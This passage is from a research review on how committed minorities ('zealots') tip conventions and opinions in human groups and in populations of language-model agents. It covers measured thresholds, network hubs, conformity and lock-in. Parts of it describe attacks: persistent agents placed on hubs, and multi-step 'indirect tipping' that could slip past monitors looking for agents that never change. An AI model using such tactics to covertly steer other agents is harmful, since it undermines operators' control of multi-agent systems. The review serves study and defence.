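$$f^* = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{b}{p}$$

If green is worth nothing extra, the threshold is 50%. If it is worth 40% of the maximum penalty, the threshold is 30%. People who think their own switch will hasten the change may switch sooner. With plausible assumptions about such beliefs, the model predicted change only in societies with thresholds below about 35%.

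| Tipping threshold | Societies that changed |
|---|---|
| 43% | 0 of 6 |
| About 40%, from penalties that the players chose | 1 of 6 |
| 30% | 6 of 6 |
| 23% | 5 of 6 |

The fitted model was right about 23 of these 24 societies. This supports a formula much more strongly than any fixed percentage, because similar participants kept or abandoned a norm depending on how much it paid.

These thresholds count everyone who has switched, so they are different from critical masses of zealots. Andreoni and colleagues used no zealots. In Centola and colleagues' experiment, the two names were equally good, so the corresponding threshold was 50%. A group with 25% zealots still switched, because chance encounters led some of the others to switch.

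Expectations also mattered. With the threshold fixed at 43%, a poll in which people stated their preferred colour led to change in five of six societies, and publishing the usual preferences in other societies led to change in four of six, though neither altered the payoffs. A zealot among people might therefore also persuade others that change is coming, while in the simple copying models it can only be copied or affect payoffs.

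### Planted cooperators in social dilemmas

In all of these experiments, people earned more by matching each other. In a public-goods game, by contrast, each person earns more by letting others contribute to the pot that benefits the group, so cooperating zealots have to spread a behaviour that costs its adopters money.

Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, arranged 24 players in networks where everyone had five neighbours. In each of ten rounds, players received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. Each contributed point returned 0.4 points to the giver and 0.4 to each neighbour, so the giver lost 0.6 points while the group of six received 2.4 in total. In some games, a computer played four positions, a zealot share of 16.7%, and always gave either everything or nothing.

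When nearly every human player had exactly one zealot as a neighbour, generous zealots raised contributions and selfish ones lowered them. To test whether generosity spread beyond the zealots' neighbours, Suri and Watts placed the four generous zealots in two adjacent pairs. Players two steps away gave slightly less than players in the same positions did when there were no zealots. Players next to two zealots gave more than those next to none but less than those next to one, which suggests that too much generosity encouraged free riding.

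In the exact theory, cooperation spreads partly because converts recruit others. Suri and Watts found direct influence but no such recruitment. The comparison is loose because their game had a stronger temptation to defect than the earlier prisoner's dilemma and allowed partial contributions. They explain that a neighbour who changes in a coordination game gives you a reason to change, which in turn gives the next person a reason, whereas a generous neighbour in a public-goods game gives you no such financial reason.

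Even so, in four of the five network types, the zealots raised other players' contributions by more than the zealots themselves gave above the usual level. Spreading the zealots out worked best, because each one influenced only its direct neighbours.

Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, found that bots that always cooperated had even less effect. They connected each of 16 people to a separate bot of this kind, in games of 30 rounds. The bots were half of all agents, but only about 18% of an average player's neighbours. Without bots, cooperation fell from 65% to 36%. Neither these bots nor bots that copied their neighbour's previous move materially changed this decline.

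The bots became effective when they could change who played with whom:

| What the cooperating bots offered people | Cooperation at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| A chance to make or cut a random tie | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A chance to connect to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to cut a tie to a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Offering people cooperators to connect to failed because it also helped defectors find people to exploit. Cutting ties to defectors let cooperators form clusters, where they eventually earned more than defectors, and this also worked when people knew which neighbours were bots. In this experiment, a fixed policy of cooperating did little on its own, and its benefit depended on removing the advantage of defecting.

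### Do people copy success at all?

The exact theory assumes that agents copy those who do well. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) tested this in *Do people imitate when making decisions?* with 144 people who played a prisoner's dilemma on small grids for 50 rounds. Some players saw their neighbours' earnings, while others saw only their neighbours' choices. Those who saw the earnings tended to switch to the action of a more successful neighbour, and this tendency grew with the difference in earnings, which resembles pairwise comparison.

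Imitation didn't sustain cooperation, which fell from about 50% to 30% within roughly ten rounds in both versions of the experiment. In a regression, participants who saw earnings cooperated slightly less. Defectors earned more, so copying successful players meant copying defectors. Earlier evidence on whether people imitate success was mixed, and some experiments found that they didn't. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* describes three experiments in which cooperators with more defecting neighbours were more likely to defect in later rounds.

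People can also learn to defect without copying anyone. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* reports that players in a public-goods game moved towards the choice that earned them most even when their groupmates were computers choosing at random. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation...*, separated information about other people's choices from information about a player's own payoffs, and argue that the payoff information matters more. To the extent that people learn from their own payoffs, a cooperating zealot's example does not affect them.

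Bots can also affect how people treat each other after the game ends. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two experiments with 4,171 people. Those told that they were playing a bot cooperated less, both with the bot and with a new human partner afterwards. Bots that reciprocated increased cooperation with the next person, and uncooperative bots reduced it. These were one-to-one games, so they do not test whether a minority of bots could convert a group. None of the experiments described here placed language-model agents as a minority among people.

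### From people to AI agents

The 25% figure comes from anonymous players with a memory of about twelve interactions and no reason to prefer either name. All of this can differ for AI agents. For example, developers choose how much an agent remembers, and in Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli's *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), language-model agents that had to agree on a word remembered five interactions. Even if those agents followed the same rule that fits people, the critical share would be 16.5%, not 24.2%.

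Reputation could raise the number of zealots needed to take over a population. Centola and colleagues' players could not tell who kept typing the new name, so they could not ignore or avoid that person. Shirado and Christakis's players had lasting names and could drop partners who behaved badly. AI agents could isolate a zealot if they had persistent identities and could choose their partners, but not if they saw only unsigned entries in a shared memory.

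People are also attached to what they already do, and experiments that use made-up names for faces don't capture this. Centola and colleagues simulated agents biased towards the established name and found that only slightly more zealots were needed, but the result depends on how strong the bias is. Starting a change can also leave people worse off. In Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, most of those who moved first would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue. A software zealot keeps to its policy regardless of its losses for as long as its operator runs it.

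The biggest difference between people and AI agents may be that AI agents can share a single model. People's preferences for one name over another vary and partly cancel out, but copies of a model can all prefer the same name. Ashery and colleagues found that populations of such copies developed a collective preference even when individual agents started without one, and that the critical share depended on which name was already established. A shared preference acts like an extra payoff that every agent receives for using the same name, so it lowers the critical share when it favours the zealots' name and raises it when it favours the established one.

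## Experiments with language-model agents that must agree on a word

Ashery and colleagues gave language models almost the same naming task that Centola and colleagues gave people. The human groups switched when about 25% of their members were zealots, but the language-model groups needed anywhere from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the word. Two later studies, which share authors with the Ashery study, tested much larger populations and then networks. Their results explain much of that range and suggest that some of the extreme values aren't critical masses.

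### Twenty-four agents and two letters

In each interaction, a program picked two agents at random, and each agent named one of two letters, Q or M. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had to say what "Player 1" should pick next, given a prompt that listed its most recent interactions, with both players' choices and points. The prompt described a 100-round game against a single "Player 2" and never mentioned a population. If an agent met a zealot and then an ordinary agent, the two would therefore have appeared in its prompt as one inconsistent partner.

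To test zealots, Ashery and colleagues first set up a settled convention by filling every ordinary agent's memory with successful interactions on one letter. The zealots always picked the other letter. The convention counted as overturned once 95% of recent interactions were matches. Every agent in a population ran on the same model.

| Model | Agents | Interactions remembered | Zealots needed to overturn M | Zealots needed to overturn Q |
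|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 5 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 3 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 5 | 10 (42%) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

With fewer zealots than this, the population settled into a mixed state, which is the plateau familiar from the theory.

M is the strong convention here, the one a population tends to settle on when all its agents start with empty memories, and Q is the weak one. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 settled on M in all 40 runs, Llama 2 in 36, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 26. If neither letter were favored, a split at least as uneven as Claude's would occur about 8% of the time, so Claude may have had no strong letter, which would fit its equal thresholds.

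The two ends of the range come from quite different set-ups. The 2% figure comes from three runs with a single zealot among 48 agents that had a shorter memory, while the 67% figure comes from ten runs with the oldest model.

### Where the collective bias comes from

A Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory showed no statistically significant preference for M, picking it 50.8% of the time. After one interaction, it repeated the letter its partner had just used in 95% to 99.7% of cases. This copying is nearly the voter model, and it still favours neither letter overall.

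The bias appears after the second interaction. An agent that failed to match twice, first saying M and hearing Q, then saying Q and hearing M, next chooses M 85% of the time. If it treated the letters alike, it would choose Q 85% of the time when the letters in this history were swapped, but it chooses Q only 45% of the time. Across the most likely histories, agents now pick M about 56% of the time. Agents therefore meet M more often, succeed with it more often and keep using it, and the small difference grows until the whole population uses M.

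A test of a single agent with no history would therefore miss the bias. Ashery and colleagues found the same kind of bias with two other prompts and with random strings in place of letters. They also found it in the base version of Llama 3.1, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions, so instruction training can't be the sole cause. The strength of the bias depends on the pair. Llama 3 populations chose X over Y and Alice over Bob in all 40 runs, but F over J in only 24.

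This bias helps zealots for the strong letter, while zealots for the weak one have to overcome it in every agent they try to convert.

Llama 3.1's result, by contrast, is "none" because Q was never a stable convention for this model. When every agent remembered only successful interactions on Q, the population switched to M without any zealots. Agents that only repeated what they had seen could not have produced the first M, so the agents must sometimes pick M spontaneously, and M must then spread. The threshold of zero therefore provides very little evidence about the power of zealots.

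### What a time limit does to a threshold

For three of the four models, the critical mass was the smallest number of zealots that overturned the convention within 30 population rounds. In the later studies, a population round has as many interactions as there are agents, so each agent takes part in about two per round. If Ashery and colleagues counted the same way, each agent had about 60 chances to change.

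A time limit can produce an apparent threshold even where none exists. The voter model has no critical mass, but the exact formula for its takeover time gives the following results for a population of 24, zealots included:

| Time limit | Fewest zealots whose mean takeover time is within it |
|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 6 (25%) |
| 30 rounds | 2 (8%) |
| 60 rounds | 1 (4%) |

An experimenter who stopped after 10 rounds could report a tipping point of 25% in a population that one zealot would eventually convert.

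Language-model agents with a memory of five aren't voter-model agents, and their plateaus suggest that at least some of the thresholds are real. Still, a group of 24 can leave a plateau by chance, so a longer wait would probably lower some of the measured thresholds. How much lower is unknown because the study doesn't report how the waiting time changes with the number of zealots. For Llama 3, the researchers first found the smallest minority that overturned the weak letter, then gave zealots the same amount of time against the strong one. The four models were therefore not all timed in the same way.

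The limit should matter less in large populations if takeover times grow with population size as they do in the naming games that Thompson and colleagues studied, exponentially when the share of zealots is below the threshold and logarithmically when it is above. Takeover would then either happen quickly or never happen in practice, except in a narrow range of zealot shares.

### Turning a model into a lookup table

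Querying a language model for every choice is too expensive with thousands of agents, so Flint, Aiello and colleagues (*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, 2026) measured each model's behaviour once and stored it.

An agent's history of up to five interactions with two possible words can take only a limited number of forms. Each interaction has four possible results (either word from the agent, either word from its partner), so the number of histories is

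$$1 + 4 + 4^2 + 4^3 + 4^4 + 4^5 = 1365$$

The researchers gave the model the prompt for each history and recorded the probability it assigned to each word. A simulated agent looks up its current history and picks a word at random using the stored probabilities. The full table of probabilities is called a policy.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the same study, checked one such policy, for Microsoft's Phi-4, against the model's written answers. They collected 1,000 answers to each history of exactly three interactions. The stored probabilities differed significantly from the written answers in 4 of 64 cases, when about 3 would be expected by chance. Simulated populations also closely matched populations of live models in the three cases they compared.

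These simulations use a copying rule measured from the model, whereas earlier simulations had to assume one. The measurement covers only this game and this prompt.

### Larger groups leave less to chance

Flint and colleagues extracted policies from Phi-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen's QwQ-32B for eleven bias-sensitive word pairs, such as he/she and old/young. Interaction sometimes amplified or reversed a preference that single agents already had, and sometimes created one in agents that started out neutral. With her/his, populations of QwQ and Phi-4 settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", though single agents of all four models behaved almost identically.

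As the population grew, the strong word won more often, until it won every run that reached agreement. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63% of runs in the smallest population shown and all of them in the largest. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents (Llama with short/tall) to about 10,000 (QwQ with Black/White).

The reason is the same as for zealots in an undecided population. A preference that every agent shares moves the group by an amount proportional to its size N, while chance moves it by only about √N. Going from 24 agents to 10,000 therefore makes the same preference about 20 times stronger relative to chance.

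Zealot thresholds measured in groups of 24 therefore can't simply be applied to large deployments. In a small group, random fluctuations can help zealots pass the tipping point, which lowers the measured threshold. A short time limit raises it. Neither effect is likely to matter much with 10,000 agents and a long run.

The preprint also analyses whether each consensus would survive a few dissenters in an infinitely large population. For most models and pairs, either the consensus on each word survives or only the consensus on the strong word does. In the first case, zealots need a critical mass to overturn either consensus, while in the second, even a tiny group can start to overturn the consensus on the weak word. In the most extreme case, a Llama population that has settled on "White" in the pair Black/White, the equations imply that the number of dissenters roughly quadruples every population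 round while they are few.

### Zealots on hubs

In all of these populations, any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed the same policies on networks. Their tests of zealots used 10,000 agents, the four models and eleven word pairs, with each word of a pair taking a turn as the established convention. There were four kinds of network:

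- a well-mixed population, in which everyone is connected to everyone else
- an unequal network, in which most agents have 4 to 9 neighbours but hubs have up to 100
- a nearly equal network, in which more than four-fifths of agents have 4 or 5 neighbours
- a regular network, in which everyone has exactly 4 neighbours

Each agent kept the same neighbours throughout a run. The critical mass was the smallest share of zealots that overturned the convention in at least half of 200 runs.

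In the two networks where agents differ in their number of neighbours, Passaro and colleagues placed the zealots in the best-connected positions, in the least-connected positions, or at random. The last column of the table follows from the study's figures on how many neighbours agents have, but doesn't appear in the study.

| Network | Position of the zealots | Median critical zealot share | Zealots' share of all connections |
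|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | Most neighbours | 2.6% | about 16% |
| Unequal | Random | 16.0% | 16% |
| Unequal | Fewest neighbours | 34.9% | about 17% |
| Nearly equal | Most neighbours | 6.4% | about 13% |
| Nearly equal | Random | 12.8% | 13% |
| Nearly equal | Fewest neighbours | 15.4% | about 13% |

On the unequal network, 260 zealots placed on hubs had the same effect as 1,600 placed at random or 3,490 placed on poorly connected agents. This ranking of placements held for every model, word pair and direction, apart from some ties.

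Measured by connections instead of agents, the three positions have almost the same median threshold (last column), though individual word pairs vary widely around the medians. The simulation chose each interacting pair by picking a connection at random, so an agent with ten times as many neighbours took part in ten times as many interactions. Hubs therefore seem to have an advantage in these runs only because they meet more agents, and the takeover depends on how often ordinary agents meet a zealot.

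The same pattern appeared in Marchant and colleagues' simulations of learning agents. It suggests estimating the risk in a real system from the share of interactions that involve a possible zealot, not the share of agents that might be zealots. If 3% of a company's agents coordinate the work of all the others, they could account for a large part of what the others see.

Passaro and colleagues point out that this kind of attack only requires placing persistent but otherwise ordinary agents in well-connected positions. The attacker doesn't have to hack any agents or send malicious messages.

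### Why a well-mixed test can overstate robustness

A well-mixed test can't reveal the effect of hubs, because it has none. But in most cases networks were also easier to overturn when the zealots' positions were random. The table gives the median critical zealot share over the word pairs, leaving out those where the convention collapsed without zealots:

| Model | Convention to overturn | Regular | Nearly equal | Unequal | Well-mixed |
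|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Strong | 12.2% | 13.4% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | Weak | 5.1% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | Strong | 12.8% | 14.7% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
| Phi-4 | Weak | 10.2% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Strong | 42.2% | 37.8% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Weak | 7.0% | 8.3% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 30.7% | 28.2% | 25.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Weak | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

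For QwQ's weak conventions, the well-mixed estimate is more than three times the figure for the regular network. For Phi-4, it is more than twice the regular-network figure in both directions.

The likely reason is that fixed neighbours let zealots outnumber the majority locally. In a well-mixed population with 12.2% zealots, every ordinary agent meets a zealot in about one interaction in eight, and the rest of its interactions support the old word. On a regular network with the same share, about one in 13 ordinary agents has at least two zealots among its four neighbours. That agent hears the new word at least half the time, and once it converts, its other neighbours keep hearing the new word from it. Passaro and colleagues didn't test this explanation for zealots, but they did reshuffle everyone's neighbours before each interaction and showed that fixed neighbours matter for reaching agreement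 in the first place.

The pattern holds for only five of the eight rows. The order is reversed for Llama's strong conventions, which are hardest to overturn on the regular network and easiest in the well-mixed population. QwQ's strong conventions show no clear trend, and Llama's weak conventions fall to so few zealots that the networks can't be ranked. A developer who tested only Llama populations with strong conventions would conclude that well-mixed tests make takeover look easier than it is on a network.

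Passaro and colleagues labeled words "strong" or "weak" according to which usually wins in a well-mixed population, but the usual winner can also depend on the network. With GPT-4o and the pair she/he, "she" won at least 95% of well-mixed runs, while on the regular network "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and all of them with 100,000. The strong convention was usually harder to overturn than the weak one. In the well-mixed population, this was true for 34 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, with 4 ties.

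GPT-4o's well-mixed threshold of 16.6% for strong conventions is almost exactly the 16.5% that the majority rule with a memory of five predicts. The match is probably a coincidence, because GPT-4o's threshold for weak conventions is only 10.2%, and the other three models have very different thresholds even though they remember just as many interactions.

### Thresholds near zero and near one hundred

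In six of Llama's word pairs, 1 to 32 zealots among 10,000 agents were enough to overturn the weak convention on the unequal and nearly equal networks. The search narrowed the critical share only to within one percentage point, or 100 agents, so the exact counts are not reliable. Such small counts still fit the stability analysis, in which a few dissenters can overturn most of Llama's weak conventions. The exact number is unimportant for such a convention, because one agent that behaves oddly for long enough might overturn it, whether or not anyone intended that.

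A condition is a combination of model, word pair, direction, network and zealot position. In 15 conditions, the convention didn't last even without zealots. All 15 involved Llama populations that started on "her" in the pair her/his or on "short" in short/tall. This implies that, as with the letter Q, these agents sometimes abandon a word that has always worked.

At the other extreme, 27 conditions needed at least 95% zealots, and 24 of these came from three QwQ word pairs. The well-mixed threshold for all three pairs was 99.2% in one direction. In the other direction, it was 1.3% for gay/straight, 0.3% for young/old and 27.5% for wife/husband.

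A threshold of 99.2% may just mean that no agent converts. In the study, a population has reached consensus when more than 98% of recent interactions are matches. If 99% of agents are zealots for one word and the remaining 1% never stop using the other, two random agents already match 98.02% of the time (0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802). If the researchers applied the same criterion to takeovers, this population would meet it without any agent converting.

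The results by position fit this reading. On the unequal network, these three pairs needed 97.7% zealots when the zealots took the best-connected positions, because only agents with few interactions were left to cause mismatches. When the zealots took the least-connected positions, the remaining agents were hubs, and the threshold rose to 100%. It would therefore be more accurate to say that no minority or majority of zealots overturned these conventions than to quote a critical mass of 99%.

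This also means that the lower end of the first study's 2% to 67% range probably reflects conventions that were barely stable to begin with. At the upper end, Llama 2 agents did convert, but only when most of their partners were zealots. If none had converted, only a little over half of all interactions would have matched with 16 zealots among 24 agents.

### Reaching a word by way of a third

All of these thresholds are for a population choosing between two words. With three or more, zealots may not have to attack the established word directly. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) examine this possibility in *Indirect tipping*. As Passaro and colleagues describe the result, a larger set of conventions creates indirect routes between stable states, and these routes change how difficult an attack is.

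Because the share of zealots needed differs so much between directions, moving a population to a word by going through a third word could take fewer zealots than moving it directly. Suppose that moving a population straight from B to A takes 40% zealots, but moving it from B to a third word C takes 8%, and from C to A takes 12%. An attacker with 12% could first have all the zealots promote C and, once the population had settled on it, have them all switch to A. These figures are invented, but the table above includes single steps that take as few zealots.

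If such routes exist, a two-word test shows only how hard it is to take the direct one. The convention that is most robust in pairwise tests could still be the weakest if it loses easily to an untested word. The agents in this attack also aren't strictly zealots, because they change strategy once, according to a plan. Someone monitoring for agents that never change their behaviour might overlook them.

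### How far the results carry

The seven models in these studies are old, dating from 2023 to early 2025, and they differ so much from one another that there is no reason to expect newer models to fall near any particular value. Newer models would also normally reason before answering. Ashery and colleagues asked for the answer before the explanation, so that the explanation couldn't influence the choice, and the extracted policies record only the probability of the next word. A model that reasoned about its history might detect that some partners never change, but we don't know whether it would then adopt their word or ignore them.

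The prompt could matter as much as the model. It presents the game as played against one partner, who may well use the same word again, so switching after a failure is sensible. An agent told that it was meeting random members of a population would have a better reason to disregard a single mismatch. Telling agents this would probably raise the thresholds, but none of the three studies varied this part of the prompt.

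The task is also very simple. Flint and colleagues tried a version in which agents gave each other short justifications for their choices, and the main effects of group size persisted, but they didn't report critical masses for it. Unlike the letters in this task, conventions between working agents, such as file formats, differ in quality and take work to change.

Every population consisted of copies of one model. The researchers see populations of mixed models as a next step, according to City St George's, the London university where several of them work. Two of the four models favour "her" and two favour "his", so a population drawn from all four might have a much weaker shared preference, or none, and might then behave more like a human group.

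The agents respond to matches and mismatches but never see how well other agents are doing, so they can't choose to copy a successful one. A zealot can change which words an agent sees and whether the agent's choice succeeds. These experiments are therefore evidence about coordination games with memory. They don't test the Moran process or pairwise comparison, and they can't show whether a zealot with a high score would spread its strategy faster than one with a low score.

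There is also very little information about time. Passaro and colleagues report the zealot share at which half the runs end in takeover, but not how many rounds the takeover takes, and none of the three studies removed the zealots afterwards. The closest thing to a measurement of waiting times comes from two word pairs on which large, well-mixed Llama populations never agree. These populations have no zealots, but they get stuck in a mixed state that only chance can end, much as a population with too few zealots gets stuck on a plateau. The table shows the average number of population rounds until they agreed:

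| Word pair | Well-mixed, 100 agents | Well-mixed, 200 agents | Regular network, 100 agents | Regular network, 200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young/old | 187 | 2,160 | 38 | 51 |
| More/less | 955 | 188,700 | 42 | 87 |

Doubling the well-mixed population made the wait about 12 times as long for one pair and nearly 200 times as long for the other. The theory predicts this steep growth for escape from a plateau, and here it comes from copying rules measured in an actual language model. On the regular network, doubling the population at most roughly doubled the wait. For young/old, populations of 100,000 agents on that network agreed within about 80 population rounds, while well-mixed populations of 1,000 or more never agreed within 100,000 rounds. For more/less, even populations on the regular network usually failed to agree at 1,000 agents and always failed at 5,000 and above.

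## Experiments with language-model agents that see what the majority thinks

In the naming game, agents learned about the population only from the partners they met. Many systems in use show an agent much more, such as a vote count or a thread with everyone's replies. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) gave language models this kind of overview and added zealots. They then removed the zealots, which none of the naming-game experiments did.

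Each population had 50 ordinary agents running on one model, and each agent held one of two opinions. The study used nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, including gun control and gun rights, renewable energy and fossil fuels, and cats and dogs. At each step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents with their opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent had no memory, and the list left out its own current opinion. The program also shuffled the list and gave every agent a new random name at each step, so no agent could recognise a zealot.

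The starting split sometimes decided the outcome. When Gemma 3 27B agents started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always settled on self-identification. When 70% started on biological sex classification, some runs ended on each option, and when 90% did, nearly all runs ended on biological sex classification. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, agents using the same model moved to renewable energy from every starting split.

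### Conformity and bias

De Marzo and colleagues measured how an agent's choice depends on the list it sees. Call the two opinions A and B, and let x be the balance of opinion, which runs from −1 when everyone holds B to +1 when everyone holds A. (The paper writes m for this balance, which is unrelated to the zealot ratio m.) For almost all models and pairs, the chance that an agent picks A closely followed the curve

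$$P(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + \tanh[\beta(x + h)]\bigr)$$

Here β is the conformity strength and h is the bias. An agent with a bias of 0.1 towards A responds as if the balance were 0.1 higher. With β = 2 and no bias, an agent that sees 75% of the others on A picks A 88% of the time, compared with 75% in the voter model. Even when the others are unanimous, it picks the other opinion about once in 55 updates, so zealots can achieve near-unanimity at most.

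Close to an even split, β = 1 gives the same response as the voter model. A small majority tends to grow if β is above 1 and to fade if β is below 1. For a population to be stable on either side, β must be above 1 and the bias must be small enough:

$$|h| < \sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}} - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}$$

The limit on the bias is 0.14 at β = 1.5, 0.27 at β = 2 and 0.43 at β = 3. With a larger bias, the population always returns to the side it prefers. De Marzo and colleagues tested this with 20 pairs per model, starting each population with 95% of the agents on the side they were biased against. The formula correctly separated the pairs for which the population stayed on that side from those for which it returned to the preferred side.

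The paper calls a population "misaligned" when it settles on the side opposite to its own bias, whether or not that conflicts with human values. For example, agents with a bias towards cats that settled on dogs would count as misaligned.

### How many zealots tip the population

Suppose everyone starts on B, and zealots for A join at a ratio of m per ordinary agent. If y is the balance among the ordinary agents, the balance that an agent sees is x = (y + m)/(1 + m). The ordinary agents are at rest when y equals the balance that their own choices produce, which is the tanh term in the curve. This gives

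$$(1+m)\,x - m = \tanh[\beta(x+h)]$$

The left side is a straight line and the right side is an S-shaped curve. With few zealots, they cross at a plateau where most agents hold B, at a tipping point, and at a state where most hold A. Adding zealots makes the line steeper until the plateau and the tipping point merge, as in the naming game. At that moment the line just touches the curve, so their slopes are equal, which means that 1 + m = β(1 − y²). Writing y as −k and combining the two conditions gives

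$$\beta(1+h) = \frac{1}{1-k} - \text{artanh}\,k, \qquad m = \beta(1-k^2) - 1$$

The equation on the left determines k, and the one on the right then gives the critical zealot ratio. For β = 2 and no bias, k is 0.637 and the ratio is 0.189, so zealots must make up about 16% of all agents. The next table gives the ratio for other values, with the share in brackets:

| Conformity strength β | Bias of 0.1 towards the zealots' side | No bias | Bias of 0.1 against it |
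|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.025 (2.4%) | 0.098 (8.9%) | 0.186 (15.6%) |
| 2 | 0.109 (9.9%) | 0.189 (15.9%) | 0.284 (22.1%) |
| 3 | 0.229 (18.6%) | 0.321 (24.3%) | 0.430 (30.1%) |

Stronger conformity makes zealots less effective because it keeps ordinary agents with the existing majority. It also makes a flip in the majority more likely to last.

De Marzo and colleagues compared the formula with experiments in which they gradually changed the zealots from 30 supporting B to 30 supporting A, and then back. The observed tipping points clustered around the predicted ones. They also write that fewer than 10% adversarial agents can be enough to tip the population in some cases, deep in the region with two stable states. But their formula gives the lowest thresholds at the edge of that region, where β is barely above 1 or the bias already favours the zealots. When the bias is against the zealots,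 a share below 10% is enough only if β is below about 1.6.

### Removing the zealots

In the lock-in test, De Marzo and colleagues added zealots to 50 ordinary agents and later withdrew them. With 35 zealots for "biological sex classification", the population switched to that opinion and kept it after the zealots left. With 225 zealots against renewable energy, the population shifted but returned to its old opinion after they left. The change lasted only if the new opinion was stable without zealots, regardless of how many had been added.

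The 35 zealots were 41% of all agents, so this test does not show that a small minority can cause lock-in. That number was also not a measured minimum, and the same pair of opinions flipped in the gradual experiment with at most 30 zealots (37.5%).

The fitted curve also implies a takeover time. In a large population with β = 2 and no bias, zealots convert half of the ordinary agents in about 1.4 rounds if there are 0.7 zealots per ordinary agent, as in the successful test. At a ratio of 0.2, just above the threshold, this takes about 22 rounds. In the voter model, the same two cases take 1.7 and 4 rounds, so conformity makes little difference when zealots are numerous but greatly slows the takeover near the threshold.

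Zealots can leave once the ordinary agents pass the tipping point that applies without zealots. With no bias, that tipping point is an even split, so 1.4 rounds would be enough in the first case. If the bias is 0.2 against the zealots' side, about 71% of the ordinary agents must convert first, which takes about 4 rounds.

How long the change then lasts depends on the bias and the size of the population. The standard approximation for escape from a plateau gives these averages for β = 2:

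| Bias against the new opinion | 50 agents | 500 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | hundreds of millions of rounds | effectively forever |
| 0.2 | about 140 rounds | billions of rounds |

A population of 50 can therefore look locked in during a short experiment and still return to its old opinion fairly soon.

The gradual experiment may have moved too quickly to measure the tipping points exactly. De Marzo and colleagues waited 50 steps after each change in the number of zealots before measuring. If a step is one agent's update, as it is elsewhere in the paper, 50 steps are a single round. The population would then lag behind each change and appear to tip later than it should.

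### How many opinions can lock in

According to the fits, two stable states exist for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% with GPT-5 mini, the last two with reasoning off or at its minimum. These percentages cover pairs that the researchers chose, not decisions that deployed agents face. They also don't measure how easily zealots could cause a flip, since the pairs hardest to flip also have two stable states.

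De Marzo and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models become more capable, because larger models followed the majority more closely than smaller ones from the same family, though the difference was pronounced in only one of the three families they compared. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found no such pattern across models. DeepSeek V4 Pro conformed 79% of the time, compared with 92% for the smaller Llama 3.3 70B and 64% for GPT-4o-mini, the least capable model tested.

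When questions have right answers, competence seems to protect a model from conforming to a wrong majority. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) measured how often a unanimous wrong group made 23 models abandon correct answers. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the rate ranged from 1.8% to 83.7%. More accurate models conformed less, while the number of parameters made no difference. Conformity was highest where a model could not check anything for itself, as with the unexplained pairs of opinions that De Marzo and colleagues used.

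### Do arguments weaken the majority's pull?

Agents in working systems usually exchange reasons as well as votes. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Physics of Agents*, using 9,600 groups of 32 agents with no zealots. Over eight rounds, each agent read two-sentence messages from its neighbours and then answered again. The questions were either competition mathematics problems with two possible answers or political statements. The prompt described each neighbour as one the agent tended to agree or disagree with.

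On the mathematics questions, majorities switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. El and colleagues fitted a rule much like the curve above, but with separate strengths for neighbours who currently held the right answer and those who held the wrong one. Among neighbours the agent tended to agree with, the pull of those who were right was only 11% to 17% stronger across the four models. The right answer therefore needs the support of 46% or 47% of these neighbours, instead of 50%, to balance the wrong one.

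How the prompt described a neighbour mattered much more. If an agent expected to disagree with a neighbour, that neighbour's influence was at least 40% weaker and in several cases nearly disappeared. Marking known zealots as unreliable might therefore greatly reduce their effect.

The comparison may understate what good arguments can do. El and colleagues told the agents answering mathematics questions to give a gut answer without working through the problem. They also selected questions on which the models' answers varied, which favours social influence over knowledge. However, the strengths being compared come from a statistical fit, and no groups saw votes without messages, so the study cannot separate the effect of an argument from other reasons why agents moved towards the right answer.

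After discussing the political statements, groups running on three of the four models drifted to the right. With Gemma 3n, the proportion of groups leaning right rose from 75% to 96%. Zealots did not cause this drift, so an experimenter who adds zealots needs a comparison group without them.

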